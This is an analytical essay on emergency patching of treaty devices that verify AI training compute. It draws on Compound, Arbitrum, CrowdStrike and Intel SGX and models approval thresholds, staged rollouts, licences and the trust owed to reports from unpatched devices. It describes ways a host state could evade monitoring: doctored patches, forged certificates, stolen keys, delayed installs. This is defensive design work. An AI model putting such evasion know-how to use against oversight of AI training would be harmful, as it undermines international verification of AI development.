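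Some honest objections would fail the test. A reviewer may suspect a hidden change without being able to trigger it, and a government may have learned of sabotage from a spy it cannot expose. The treaty could give such a state one fixed extension, perhaps a week, to find evidence. In return, the state could agree to pause its large training runs for that week and let inspectors confirm the pause by monitoring the power supply. An honest state would lose a week of work, while a state using the flaw to hide a training run would have to interrupt that run. The pause would not work against a state that had a secret data centre or wanted the flaw only to steal a rival's model.

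Somebody must also decide when an objection has been answered. Under the protocol for AI programs, the objector has to acknowledge the rebuttal, and a proposal fails if the rounds run out. A stalling state could use those rules to block a patch by refusing to acknowledge any rebuttal. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), which discusses vetoes over research, recommends an appeal to an independent authority, set grounds for appeal and a date for reviewing the veto. A technical panel could hear appeals about firmware, although the United States and China might struggle to agree on its members.

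Even a clear ruling would not install the patch, because a device that requires five signatures will not accept four. A ruling could affect the devices only if the states had programmed them in advance to accept fewer signatures in such a case. Ansari lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory as an open question for shared control of AI training, and notes that nobody has built a prototype.

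## Can states agree an emergency procedure in advance?

States can agree an emergency procedure in advance, but only lowering the number of signatures required would be dangerous. In the model of five approvers, requiring two signatures instead of the usual four cuts the average wait from 12.8 to 4.5 days and the chance that the flaw is exploited before approval from 45 to 19 percent. It also raises a doctored patch's chance of passing from 3 to 47 percent. A safer procedure would first switch off the vulnerable function, then allow a small temporary patch that expires unless four of the five approvers sign it.

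The best evidence on emergency rules comes from blockchains, which are records that many computers maintain jointly. Programs that run on a blockchain can hold billions of dollars, and people who don't trust each other often vote on changes to the code. Many of these programs have a faster procedure for emergencies.

### Nine days without a switch at Compound

Compound is a lending program on the Ethereum blockchain. Holders of its COMP token vote on changes, and the program also rewards lending and borrowing with COMP. In September 2021 holders approved an update by 729,781 votes to none. It contained a bug that let some users claim far more COMP than they were due.

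Nobody could stop the payments. Robert Leshner, the founder of Compound Labs, said that any change needed a seven-day process (The Block, *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*). The delay was meant to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through (Blockworks, *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards*). The dates below are from Compound (2021), except the 1 October figure, which is from Morris (2021), *Compound protocol bug accidentally sends $90 million to users*.

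| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 September | The faulty update, Proposal 62, takes effect |
| Within hours of the bug's discovery | A developer submits Proposal 63, which would suspend COMP rewards |
| 1 October | The mistaken payments exceed $90 million |
| 6 October | The developer cancels Proposal 63 after the vote, because it would break other programs that collect COMP |
| 8 October | Proposal 64 takes effect and fixes the bug without breaking those programs |

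Users wrongly claimed about 363,000 COMP, well above the 280,000 that Leshner had first given as the worst case. They returned 163,000, and the remaining 200,000 were worth roughly $60 million at the time.

A switch to turn off the reward function could have stopped most of this on the first day, but only if somebody had tested it beforehand. Proposal 63 was such a switch, but it was written in a hurry, and 87 percent of the votes supported it before its author realised what it would break. A switch that stops a treaty device from merging logs could also crash the software that manages training runs, so states should test it before they need it.

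After the bug, Tally, which covers blockchain votes, described two remedies. A small committee could make emergency changes, or urgent proposals could have a shorter delay and a higher approval threshold. Arbitrum combines the two.

### Arbitrum's Security Council

Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions on behalf of Ethereum. Holders of its ARB token can vote to change the software, but *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* requires steps that take at least 42 days. In a "true security emergency", an elected council of 12 can change the software immediately if nine members sign. The council must then publish a report justifying the change. Nine members can also approve routine changes without a token-holder vote, but the waiting periods still apply.

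The Arbitrum Security Council has 12 seats, and its emergency changes skip the delay that applies to routine ones but need the same nine signatures. Routine changes once needed only seven, according to ChainSecurity's *Arbitrum Security Council AIP*. Four members can now block any change by refusing to sign, so no organisation should hold more than three seats.

A treaty could not copy this directly, because Arbitrum's delay is a timer that the council can skip, while a treaty's delay is the time states need to review the patch.

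The council has used its emergency power in very different ways:

| Date | Change | Time from notice to action | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Software upgrade to fix two flaws that could halt the network | 7 days | Yes |
| October 2025 | One changed setting | 2 hours 7 minutes | No |
| April 2026 | Temporary upgrade to seize stolen funds | Not published | None mentioned |
| May 2026 | One added check that blocks one command | 66 hours | No |

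The October 2025 action was fast because the change was simple and the members were ready. The Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) reports that 11 of the 12 members were available to meet 22 minutes after the first notice.

In September 2024, much of the work came before the Arbitrum Security Council knew about the flaws. Trail of Bits' *Offchain Labs Stylus Emergency Fixes* (2024) dates the start of its audit to 6 September, 12 days before the council's first notice. The members received the code and the audit report on the morning of 21 September, and enough of them had signed by the following evening, according to the council's *Security Council Emergency Action Transparency Report* (2024). They then waited until 25 September so that operators could update their computers.

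During those days the operators had the new program but not its source code. The council had prepared an order to pause only the type of contract affected by the flaws, in case an attacker worked them out from the program. It never needed the order, but a treaty could similarly have a limited pause ready while states review a patch.

The May 2026 action is the closest precedent for a narrow emergency patch. A flaw let anyone send a command that would have stopped voters from upgrading the network. According to the Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council added a check that rejected that exact command and left the full repair for a later upgrade. The council could take 66 hours because such a command takes effect only after seven days. A treaty device could gain similar protection against forged readings if its certificates became final only after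 a week, but the delay would not help against a flaw that leaks models.

The Arbitrum Security Council's most controversial action came in April 2026, after the theft of $292 million from a program called Kelp DAO. The council moved 30,766 of the stolen Ether, worth about $70 million, out of the thief's reach. To do so, it installed a function that could impersonate any sender, used it once and restored the original code in the same step. Several people who replied to *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council's post announcing the seizure, supported the result but objected that no published criteria limited the power. One pointed out that the council could install the function again for any purpose.

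Reversing the measure took much longer. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reported that token holders voted in May to release the money, with 90.96 percent in favour, but that a court order restricted the transfer because people with legal claims against North Korea wanted the money. Even without the court order, the ordinary steps would have taken another 35 days, according to Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO approves 70m ETH release despite court imposed restraining order*.

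The token holders have the formal right to abolish the council, but L2BEAT's *Arbitrum One* concludes that they cannot override it in practice. Their decision would take effect about 17 days after the vote, and nine council members could cancel it before then. A treaty's emergency body should therefore have no power over decisions about its own future.

### Why states are different from token holders

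Arbitrum's council members receive $5,000 a month in ARB and must act in the network's interest, according to *Security Council Members*. A government's reviewers represent only their own country, which may gain from leaving a flaw unpatched.

*Strong Federations* (Dilley, Poelstra and colleagues, 2016) is a closer comparison because it describes a blockchain designed for organisations that distrust each other. Most members must sign each software update. The paper proposes that every member have a similar amount of money in the system, perhaps backed by insurance or a bond, so that all of them lose if it fails. It acknowledges that a group of malicious members could still block every upgrade, and leaves that problem to later research. States could post bonds too, but probably none large enough to outweigh the advantage of a lead in AI.

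Theft on a blockchain is also easy to see, because anyone can watch the money move. A host state that forges treaty readings would try to hide it, so the emergency might begin with an engineer's report long after the attack. Some blockchain losses can also be reversed, as when Compound's users returned 163,000 COMP, but nobody can take back an AI model once it has been copied.

In the Kelp DAO case, Arbitrum's leaders feared that asking all the token holders would warn the thief, whom investigators had linked to North Korea. A small council had the power to act without asking them. States in a treaty would face the same problem, because the attacker may be one of the five approvers. But any rule that let the other four act in secret would also let them act against an innocent state.

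### Four emergency powers

| Power | What states approve beforehand | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional patch | The part of the firmware it may change | Can restore normal monitoring | Adds code after a short review |
| Pre-signed safe configuration | A complete, simpler version of the firmware | Adds no new code | May contain the same flaw |
| Switching off a function | Each switch and its effects | Fast, with little to review | Monitoring loses that function |
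| Shutting down and replacing the device | The replacement and who supplies it | Works even if an attacker has the keys | Chips or monitoring stop, perhaps for months |

Switching off a function suits the first hours of most emergencies. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) examined 52 emergency interventions on blockchains. Small groups that held the necessary keys typically acted within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, while appointed councils typically took 60 to 90 minutes. Decisions by full vote took days or weeks.

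Elem and Talmon also found that narrow interventions, aimed at one function or account, did no worse than halting a whole program or network. Narrow interventions took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 114 for broad ones, and contained an average of 43.5 percent of the damage, compared with 40.4 percent. The two types were used against different attacks, so this small gap doesn't establish that narrow action is better. A narrow intervention can also leave another route open. In November 2025, Sonic Labs froze a thief's account within two hours, but the thief still got away with 78.5 percent of the money because the freeze didn't cover transfers authorised through another address.

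Even a power only to block changes needs limits. ENS, a naming service for blockchain addresses, has a council that can cancel harmful proposals but cannot make or amend any, according to ENS's *Security Council*. If attackers took over the council, they could cancel every proposal, including one to remove them. ENS limits this danger by letting anyone remove the council's power after two years.

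**A safe configuration** is useful when nobody knows exactly where the flaw is. All five states would review it in advance, and every device would store a copy. Like the baseline ruleset, it could leave out log merging. The device would need a separate version counter for it, because rollback protection might otherwise reject it as too old. The device would also need to require a fresh order from the approvers before installing it. Otherwise, because its signatures stay valid, a host could install it whenever it wanted weaker monitoring.

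**Shutting down and replacing the device** may be the only option after an attacker has stolen its attestation key or broken its update check. In a design by Dilley and colleagues, computers erase their own keys if they detect tampering, which can freeze the network. The designers accept this because a late payment is better than a stolen one. But it is hard to keep such a drastic power usable. The lending program MakerDAO abandoned its emergency shutdown, which Elem and Talmon attribute to the risk of malicious use and the enormous cost of unwinding everyone's positions. States would need inspected spare devices in storage to make the threat of a shutdown credible.

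### Rules for a provisional patch

Once a switch has stopped the attack, a provisional patch can restore the lost function. States have to settle five questions about such patches in the treaty before any flaw appears, just as the EU's certification scheme can assess a company's patching process in advance.

Arbitrum's council decides for itself what counts as an emergency. A treaty could instead require evidence, in the form of an input that makes the current firmware break one of a few listed rules, such as keeping the host's data secret or counting every operation. A joint technical office would try the input on a spare device. Two approvers would then have to agree that the case was urgent, so the office could not declare an emergency alone. Elem and Talmon likewise recommend publishing the criteria before any incident.

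If two signatures were enough to approve an emergency patch, a pair of allies could install whatever they liked. The treaty could require the two signatures to come from different blocs. If the five approvers were two pairs of allies and one neutral state, this rule would lengthen the average wait only from 4.5 to 5.2 days.

The two-signature rule is still a bad choice without other limits. It lowers the risk of exploitation by 25 percentage points on every patch, but raises the risk from hidden changes by 44 points on the one patch in 20 that is doctored. The rule is therefore worthwhile only if a hidden change does less than about 12 times as much harm as an exploited flaw, and a change that corrupts reports for years could easily do more.

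Refusals can reduce the risk without slowing down legitimate patches. Two refusals already block full approval, so they should also cancel a provisional patch. A doctored patch would then pass only if at least two of the first three reviewers to answer missed the change. The probability of that is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 22 percent. If one refusal with proof were enough to cancel the patch, the probability would be 0.3², or 9 percent.

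**When does it expire?** Suppose that a hidden change which nobody removes stays in use for three years. The calculation below gives the average time a doctored patch would run, counting those that never pass as zero days:

- Four signatures required: 3.1% × 1,095 days = 34 days
- Two signatures and no expiry: 47% × 1,095 days = 515 days
- Two signatures, with expiry after 21 days unless four approvers sign: 44% × 21 days + 3.1% × 1,095 days = 43 days

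Expiry therefore removes almost all of the extra time that the lower threshold would give a doctored patch. A shorter lifetime would remove slightly more, but honest reviewers might not finish in time. The next table gives the chance that a clean patch expires before the fourth signature, counting from the second signature.

| Lifetime of the provisional patch | All five approvers answer | One approver never answers |
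|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 15% | 43% |
| 21 days | 4% | 23% |
| 30 days | 0.7% | 10% |

An emergency patch must not be able to access keys, the operation count or outgoing messages, and the device itself has to enforce that limit. Having the patch expire does not help if it leaks an encryption key on its first day.

One way would be to build an empty slot for a filter in front of the log-merging code. A provisional patch could only fill that slot. The filter would accept each incoming log unchanged or reject it, and if it rejected one, the device would not certify the run. A doctored filter could reject genuine logs, which operators would soon notice, or fail to block the attack, but it could not change the count. Arbitrum already enforces some limits this way. L2BEAT reports that in September 2026 Arbitrum added a contract that can only turn one kind of fee on or off, and that anyone can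 remove the contract's power after a set date.

A filter can only fix flaws that depend on recognisable inputs. If the device adds up ordinary logs incorrectly, the filter would have to reject nearly all of them. The states would then have to leave merging switched off until four of them had approved a full patch.

All five states would continue the audit while the filter was in use. The technical office would publish its evidence that there had been an emergency afterwards, as Arbitrum's council must, once the details could no longer help an attacker.

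### An emergency, hour by hour

In this example, an attacker can again use a malformed log to run software on devices with version 7. The devices should receive a short daily status message that computers in at least three approving states sign automatically. A device that receives none for 48 hours stops merging logs, on the same principle as the deadman's switch.

The review times are the averages from the model of five approvers, and the other times are invented.

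| Hour | What happens | Effect on the devices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An engineer sends the technical office a log that triggers the flaw | All are open to attack |
| 4 | The office reproduces the attack and tells the approvers only that log merging is unsafe | All are still open to attack |
| 10 | Two approvers from different blocs sign an order to stop merging | The order goes out with the next status message |
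| 34 | The last cooperating operator has delivered the message | Merging is off, so large training runs get no certificates |
| 58 | Any device whose operator blocked the message has gone 48 hours without one | Merging is off there too |
| 72 | The patch author gives all five approvers the filter at the same moment | No change |
| 180 | The second approver signs the filter, 4.5 days after receiving it | Merging resumes on each device that installs the filter |
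| 380 | The fourth approver signs, 12.8 days after receiving it | The filter becomes permanent |
| 684 | If the fourth signature has not arrived, the filter expires | Merging stops again |

At a hazard of 5 percent a day, the chance of an attack in the first 34 hours is 7 percent. Without the switch, the devices would remain open to attack while the approvers studied the filter. If sharing the filter raised the hazard to 25 percent a day, as in the earlier model, the chance of an attack before the second signature would be 59 percent. The drawback of the switch is that large training runs go uncertified for at least six days.

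The switch cannot protect a device that an attacker already controls, because the attacker's software could ignore the order and falsely report that merging was off. The switch also has to last long enough for the second approver to sign the filter. If it expires after two weeks, at hour 346, there is a 4 percent chance that it will expire before that signature. The treaty could let three approvers renew it.

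### Invented emergencies and patches that never end

A state might invent an emergency to interrupt a rival's training runs. The evidence rule makes this difficult because the state would have to supply a real flaw. The order would also stop merging in every country, including its own. But a state with few monitored chips would lose little, and it could collect several flaws and report them one at a time. Each report would at least reveal a flaw that the state could have exploited, and lead to its repair.

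A state could prepare a doctored filter for a genuine flaw and then report the flaw. The evidence rule would not stop this, which is the main reason for restricting what a filter can do.

Temporary measures also tend to last. Elem and Talmon cite Israel's state of emergency, which the country has renewed repeatedly since 1948, partly because other legal provisions depend on it. A treaty device can enforce an expiry date more strictly than a parliament can, provided its clock is reliable. Petrie and Aarne include accurate timekeeping in their design goals. But two states could get around the date by changing one character in the filter, which would give it a new hash, and submitting it again. The device should therefore refuse any second provisional filter for the same slot within, say, three months, unless four approvers sign it. If another flaw appeared in that time, the states could still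 switch merging off.

The most serious objection is that the flaw could return when the filter expires. If the device removed the filter at hour 684, it would go back to the vulnerable version 7, and by then all five governments would know how to attack it. The device should switch merging off instead, as in the example.

That makes the devices safe but gives a stalling state some leverage over everyone's certificates. With one silent approver, a clean filter has a 23 percent chance of expiring after 21 days. Letting three approvers extend it once by 21 days would lower that chance to 3 percent. If two approvers stalled, the filter would expire whatever the deadline, and the states would have to settle the dispute without certificates for large runs.

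The emergency powers should not lapse on a fixed date. In November 2025, thieves exploited a rounding error in the trading program Balancer and took more than $100 million across nine networks, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). Balancer's developers could pause each pool of money, but only for a limited period after its creation. Rekt's *Balancer* reports that they froze the newer pools about 21 minutes after the first alert, but that this power had expired for many of the older ones. Elem and Talmon recommend ending such a power only after the code has passed specific security tests. For verification firmware, that could mean keeping the emergency powers until four approvers agree to remove them, while each use still expires within weeks.

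## In what order should devices be patched, and what can be trusted meanwhile?

A small group of devices in every host state should get the patch first, and all the others should get it together about a day later. Starting with a small group limits the damage if the patch is faulty. Patching the rest together prevents any state from keeping an exploitable device after its rivals' devices have been patched. Until a device has the patch, its reports may be little more reliable than the host state's own claims, so other states need evidence that does not pass through the flawed firmware.

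In the emergency timeline, every device could install the filter as soon as two approvers had signed it. Updating every machine at once is risky even without sabotage, as the security company CrowdStrike found in July 2024.

### What CrowdStrike skipped

CrowdStrike's program Falcon watches computers for signs of an attack. The company updated it with new versions of the program and with small data files that define what behaviour it looks for. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions went to the company's own staff first, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike did not release the data files in stages.

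CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a miscount. A program version released in February defined a new type of detection rule with 21 fields, but the code supplied only 20 values. The tests missed this because they let the 21st field match anything, so the program never looked for a value there. The first four rules of this type did the same and worked normally. On 19 July a new rule required a specific value in the 21st field, so the program read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. A tool that checked rules before release had approved this one because it was also built for 21 values.

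CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had affected about 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Many of the affected computers ran critical services. Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers and published instructions for repairing machines by hand. Ten days after the failure, about 99 percent of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online.

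Sending the update to a few hundred computers first would almost certainly have revealed the fault, because affected machines soon crashed. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing updates to a small test group and then to successively larger groups, called rings, with a waiting period after each ring. It has also added a way to withdraw a bad file. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) says that Falcon can now detect repeated crashes and switch itself to a safe mode. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) requires members of the company's programme for security vendors to release updates gradually and monitor them.

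Treaty designers could easily repeat the mistake of treating data as safer than code. Petrie and Aarne would let a smaller majority approve parameter changes, but these should still go through every stage of the rollout. Recovery would be harder than it was for CrowdStrike's customers, because opening a sealed device to repair it would trigger its tamper protection. Each device therefore needs a small recovery program, in separate memory, that can install a signed update even if the main firmware crashes at every start.

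### A staged rollout, step by step

CISA, FBI and ACSC's *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), guidance from American and Australian government agencies, describes the usual stages for commercial software. For 10,000 treaty devices, they could work like this:

1. **Test devices.** Each approver installs version 8 on spare devices attached to real AI chips and replays recorded work, including the log that triggers the flaw.
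2. **First group.** Operators install it on 100 devices, 1 percent of those in each host state.
3. **Health checks.** For a day, the approvers check that these devices start, attest to version 8 and count operations correctly.
4. **Halt or continue.** If the results are outside limits agreed in advance, the rollout stops automatically. Otherwise it continues.
5. **The rest.** Operators install version 8 on the other 9,900 devices.
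6. **Confirmation.** Every device attests to the new version, and inspectors look for any that do not answer.

A first group of 100 devices will reveal common faults but often miss rare ones. If a fault affects one device in 100, the group has a 63 percent chance of including an affected device. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 300 devices. CISA, FBI and ACSC also list differences in hardware, firmware settings and location that a test should cover. The first group should include every type of AI chip that the devices monitor.

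Checking the count is harder than noticing a crash. Chips that share a training run often do nearly the same amount of work, so the approvers could compare the counts from patched devices with those from unpatched neighbours. They might halt the rollout if the counts differed by more than 1 percent, for example. This would reveal a patch that miscounts ordinary work, but not one that fails to count some work only after receiving a secret signal.

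**Halt conditions.** Suppose one device in 200 normally fails to restart after any update. If three failures among 100 devices halted the rollout, a sound patch would be halted only 1.4 percent of the time. But a host state that wanted to keep version 7 could force a halt by cutting the power to three devices. The treaty could therefore require failures in at least two host states before halting the rollout everywhere. If devices failed in only one state, inspectors would go there while the other states continued patching.

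CrowdStrike could return computers to an earlier file, but returning a treaty device from version 8 to version 7 would restore the flaw that version 8 fixes. The device could keep version 7 in reserve for an hour while version 8 tests itself, and raise its version counter to block version 7 only after version 8 passes. If a problem appears later, the device should switch off the faulty function. CISA, FBI and ACSC similarly describe disabling certain configurations so that a system keeps working in a reduced form. A treaty device in that state must not certify large runs, or a host could crash it on purpose to escape monitoring.

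### Why rivals cannot simply take turns

Under a treaty, the last group to receive a patch may include the attacker, whereas a company's customers usually all want the patch. By the time the first group installs version 8, all the approvers have seen the fix and the operators in every host state have the binary. A capable team might turn that binary into an attack on unpatched devices within a day.

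Aarne and Petrie identify another problem. A state can secretly delay installing an update until the others have finished, and it is then the only state that can still break the new rules. With a security patch, it would be the only state whose devices still had the flaw. Rollback protection makes this worse because the other states' devices cannot return to the old version.

There are several ways to choose the first group of devices to patch. Patching the same percentage in each host state leaves every state with the same share of exploitable devices. If five host states each patched 20 devices instead, that would cover 5 percent of the devices in a state with 400 but only 0.4 percent in a state with 4,500.

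The host should not choose which devices go first, because it could pick a data centre that does only harmless work. A public lottery prevents this. Each state commits to a secret random number by publishing its hash. All the states then reveal their numbers, which are combined to select the devices. The last state to reveal could work out the result early and withhold its number if it disliked the selection. The treaty could discourage this by putting all of that state's devices in the first group.

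The lottery should select whole clusters of connected chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that devices could refuse to share advanced models with any device that cannot attest to recent enough firmware. If version 8 likewise rejected logs from version 7, a few patched devices scattered across a cluster could not work with their neighbours. This rule would later put pressure on a late installer to patch, because its unpatched devices could not join a certified run with patched ones.

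**Simultaneous installation** removes the advantage of patching last. Operators would load an encrypted copy of version 8 in advance, and the approvers would publish the decryption key at a fixed hour. Any device that had not installed the update within an hour would stop merging logs. But a fault that did not appear on the test devices would affect every state at once.

The table below compares four schedules. It assumes a 25 percent daily hazard, the rate the earlier model used once the patch circulates, and measures time from when the first group installs version 8.

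| Schedule for 10,000 devices | Devices in the first group | Average further time on version 7 | Chance of a first attack before the last group installs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 10,000 | None | 0% |
| 1%, then the rest after a day | 100 | 1 day | 22% |
| 1%, then 10% after a day, then the rest after three days | 100 | 2.8 days | 53% |
| 1%, then 10% after a week, then the rest after two weeks | 100 | 13.2 days | 97% |

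The one-day schedule gets most of the benefit of staging with fairly little downside. A longer one makes sense if the states have already switched off the vulnerable function, because they then go without certificates for large runs while they wait, but the flaw is not left open. A state that installs late also goes without those certificates, so it has less reason to delay. If the attack leaks models and no switch can block it, the states may be right to skip the first group and rely on the test devices.

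### Licences and the last unpatched device

A patching schedule needs a way to make operators follow it. The licences that Petrie and Aarne propose would provide one, because a chip would stop working if its licence expired or its firmware was older than the licence allowed.

But a licence issued the day before the minimum changes still allows version 7, so three-month licences permit a three-month delay. If renewals are spread evenly over the year, two-thirds of devices could still run version 7 after 30 days. A host that learned of the flaw early could keep all its devices on version 7 for nearly three months by renewing their licences just before the change.

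The states can prevent that last trick by giving all licences the same expiry date, so that renewing early gains nothing. They can also make licences shorter, though this makes the devices somewhat less reliable. With 10,000 devices, three-month licences require 40,000 renewals a year and weekly licences about 520,000. If one renewal in 10,000 fails, accidental stoppages rise from four a year to 52. That increase seems acceptable if it cuts the longest delay from three months to a week, provided that operators can quickly request a replacement licence.

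Even a short licence could fail in two ways. First, some devices might measure time by counting the chip's working cycles, and Petrie and Aarne warn that an operator could leave such a chip idle to save licensed time for later. They suggest usage reports as a remedy, though a secure clock would avoid the problem. Second, Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a licence from any of several major states, but any of those states could then keep its own devices on version 7, as with secret extensions. The minimum version should therefore be set by a separate order that needs as many signatures as a patch, and each device should remember the highest minimum it has received. A host could still keep that order from its devices, so each licence should also carry a recent copy.

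### How Intel withdraws trust from unpatched processors

Intel has had to decide many times when to stop trusting a processor that lacks a patch. Its Software Guard Extensions (SGX) create a protected area, called an enclave, that even the computer's owner should not be able to read. Outsiders can check the enclave through attestation.

Intel responds to a serious flaw with a process that its *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* calls TCB recovery. Intel releases new microcode, computer makers include it in their start-up firmware, and owners install that firmware. Intel also updates the data that verifiers use to judge attestations, so that unpatched processors count as out of date.

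van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, in *SoK*, a study better known as SGX.Fail, measured how long the computer makers took. They downloaded every firmware update they could find from six manufacturers and searched the files for fixes to six SGX flaws. The median delay after a flaw became public ranged from 25 days at HP to 125 days at Lenovo, and the middle manufacturer took 52 days. These figures are optimistic in two ways. They leave out products that never received a fix, and they stop when the fix became available, although owners often had to install it by hand.

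Microsoft could deliver some of the same microcode through Windows much sooner, within a week for half of the flaws. On the older SGX machines, however, this did not restore trust, because the processor derived its attestation keys before Windows started and so still reported its old security version. Intel later let operating systems update that version on newer machines. Designers of a treaty device should check that whoever delivers an urgent fix can also update the security version the device attests to.

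Intel was slow to withdraw trust in one case. It announced a group of flaws on 9 August 2022, but affected machines still counted as fully trusted two months later. Intel had planned to change their status by 7 March 2023, almost seven months after the announcement. After van Schaik and colleagues reported their findings, it moved the date up to 29 November 2022 for some machines, and popular servers and desktops followed in January.

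The delay was meant to give users time to update. Intel explains that declaring machines out of date immediately could cut off a large share of a service's users. But a grace period means accepting reports from machines with a publicly known flaw. Intel now leaves part of this choice to the verifier, who can request "early" or "standard" data. The standard data is the default and lags the early data by 12 months. A verifier that never changes the setting could therefore trust an unpatched processor for a year longer than one that chooses "early".

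The owner of the machines can create a grace period too. Intel describes how a company can download the old verification data the day before new data appear, then use them until they expire while it updates its machines. This is convenient when a company checks its own computers, but under a treaty the owner is the host state, so the other states must obtain the current data themselves rather than rely on the host's copy.

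In 2025, researchers with physical access to a server extracted a genuine attestation key and used it to sign false reports. Intel updated its lists of revoked keys and asked verifiers to refresh any list from before 9 November. A sample checking tool with an older list kept accepting the false reports.

Because of these attacks, who has custody of a machine matters as much as whether it is patched. Revocation worked here because the researchers published their work. A host state that stole a key would keep the theft secret and use the key sparingly, so the other states might never know which key to revoke.

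### What is a report from an unpatched device worth?

A certificate is useful evidence only if a cheating state would have trouble producing one. Suppose other states think there is a 10 percent chance that a host trained a forbidden model last month. An independent check, such as an inspection, catches a cheating host 80 percent of the time. An honest host always passes that check and can always show a certificate. The table gives the chance that the host cheated after each piece of evidence.

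| Evidence for last month | Remaining chance that the host cheated |
|---|---|
| Certificate from a sound device, which a cheat could forge 1% of the time | 0.1% |
| Certificate that a cheat could forge half the time | 5.3% |
| Certificate that a cheat could always forge | 10% |
| The same certificate and one independent check | 2.2% |
| The same certificate and two independent checks | 0.4% |

If the host can definitely forge certificates, a certificate is no evidence against cheating. Two imperfect checks still reduce the chance of cheating to less than half a percent, provided the same trick cannot defeat both.

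States should therefore mark reports as doubtful and keep them. Intel offers a model for this, since its attestation service tells a verifier a processor's patch status, the date of its patch level and which security advisories apply. The verifier can set its own rules for each. For the flaw in the log-merging code, the states could sort reports by date:

- **Before version 7 was installed:** unaffected, if version 7 introduced the flaw.
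- **From then until the approvers received the patch:** questionable, because somebody may have found the flaw earlier.
- **From then until the device installed version 8:** doubtful until other evidence supports the report.
- **After installation:** sound, unless an attacker had already stolen the key or left other software on the device.

One unpatched device can cast doubt on an entire training run, because the other devices' logs incorporate its log. If 1 percent of devices are unpatched and spread at random, a run on 100 chips has a 63 percent chance of including at least one, and a run on 1,000 chips almost certainly includes one. Each certificate should list the firmware versions of the devices that contributed to it, so that the states can tell which runs need further checks.

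### Rechecking what the devices recorded

If version 7 merged logs incorrectly because of an accidental bug, the states can merge them again with version 8, provided the devices kept the original logs. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a description of one chip's work requires about 10 kilobytes per second. Over 90 days, that is about 78 gigabytes per chip, which fits on an ordinary drive.

An attacker who ran software on the device could have changed its logs. To limit this, each device could send a hash of its latest logs to the other states every hour. That protects records made before the attack, but a device the attacker already controls can write a false log and send a valid hash of it.

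Random snapshots of the chip's memory are harder to fake consistently. Petrie and Aarne adopt a method from Shavit in which the device stores a hash of each snapshot. During an audit, the developer must produce the full snapshots, along with the code and data that show how one led to the next. If a chip spent a tenth of its time on forbidden work, 30 snapshots would have a 96 percent chance of catching it. The attacker must not control when the device takes snapshots, so the timing should come from separate hardware.

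The full snapshots would reveal the developer's secrets to the auditors. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping logs on site and opening them only after an incident, like an aircraft's black box, or releasing them after a delay. They also suggest running an AI model locally to examine the records, so that only its findings leave the building. The host and the other states would have to agree on that model and the computer it runs on, and they should do so before an emergency.

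### Watching from outside the device

| Substitute | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Power meters | An upper limit on the amount of computing | Whether many small runs were really one large run |
| Network meters | Whether groups of chips exchanged enough data to train together | What the chips calculated |
| Seals and cameras | Whether somebody opened, moved or reconnected equipment | An attack through the device's normal inputs |
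| Extra inspections | Whether equipment and records match what the host declared | A secret data centre |
| A pause in large runs | That no more doubtful work is accumulating | Anything that happened before the pause |

A power meter on the building's supply line does not depend on version 7. If the best available chips perform a trillion operations per joule, a 10-megawatt data centre can perform at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If the treaty allowed 10²⁶ operations per model, the meter reading alone would rule out a violation at that site during the month, unless the host continued training a model it had started earlier. A 100-megawatt site could exceed the limit in 12 days, so its meter reading would be much weaker evidence. Inspectors would also have to look for generators and other supplies that bypass the meter.

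At a large site, the main uncertainty is whether runs that look separate are parts of the same run, and power readings can't settle that. Network meters might, because chips that train one model exchange a great deal of data. States could also install equipment that delays traffic between groups of chips. Petrie and Aarne think that even a few seconds of delay could significantly slow an attempt to combine separate runs. They would put the delay in the monitoring device, but while that device has an unpatched flaw, the delay would have to be in a separate box with different code. Otherwise, someone could use the same flaw to switch it off.

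Seals and cameras would help protect these meters and the cables between them, but Petrie and Aarne note that attackers have reportedly defeated some of the seals used in nuclear verification. Repairs are another weak point, because a technician who replaces a broken part has a good excuse to open the enclosure. Inspectors could watch each repair and keep the old part for examination.

All of this equipment needs to be in place before an emergency. A host that agrees in principle to extra inspections could still spend weeks negotiating where inspectors may go. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state caught cheating might accept temporary, more intrusive inspections to restore trust. The treaty could set out the same measures for a flaw that is nobody's fault, so accepting them would not look like an admission of guilt.

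**Pausing the work** is the simplest way to limit doubtful reports. The pause should apply only to large runs, and power meters can confirm it. Inspectors would need to seal the storage that holds partly trained models, since a host could otherwise copy one to a secret data centre and continue training it there. A pause of a few days during a quick rollout seems tolerable, but a three-month pause while old licences expire does not, so short licences also make a pause more realistic.

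### What a stolen signing key destroys

A patch does not undo the theft of a signing key, as the AMD case showed. Other states cannot tell the thief's false reports from the device's real ones, because both carry valid signatures. They also may not know when the theft happened, so they may have to doubt every report since the first day the key could have been stolen.

Some reports from before the theft can still be trusted if the device added a hash of each report to a transparency log as soon as it made the report. A log entry from before the theft shows that the report already existed, and the thief cannot insert a false entry with an earlier date. Reports from after the theft need evidence from outside the device, such as a power reading or an inspection.

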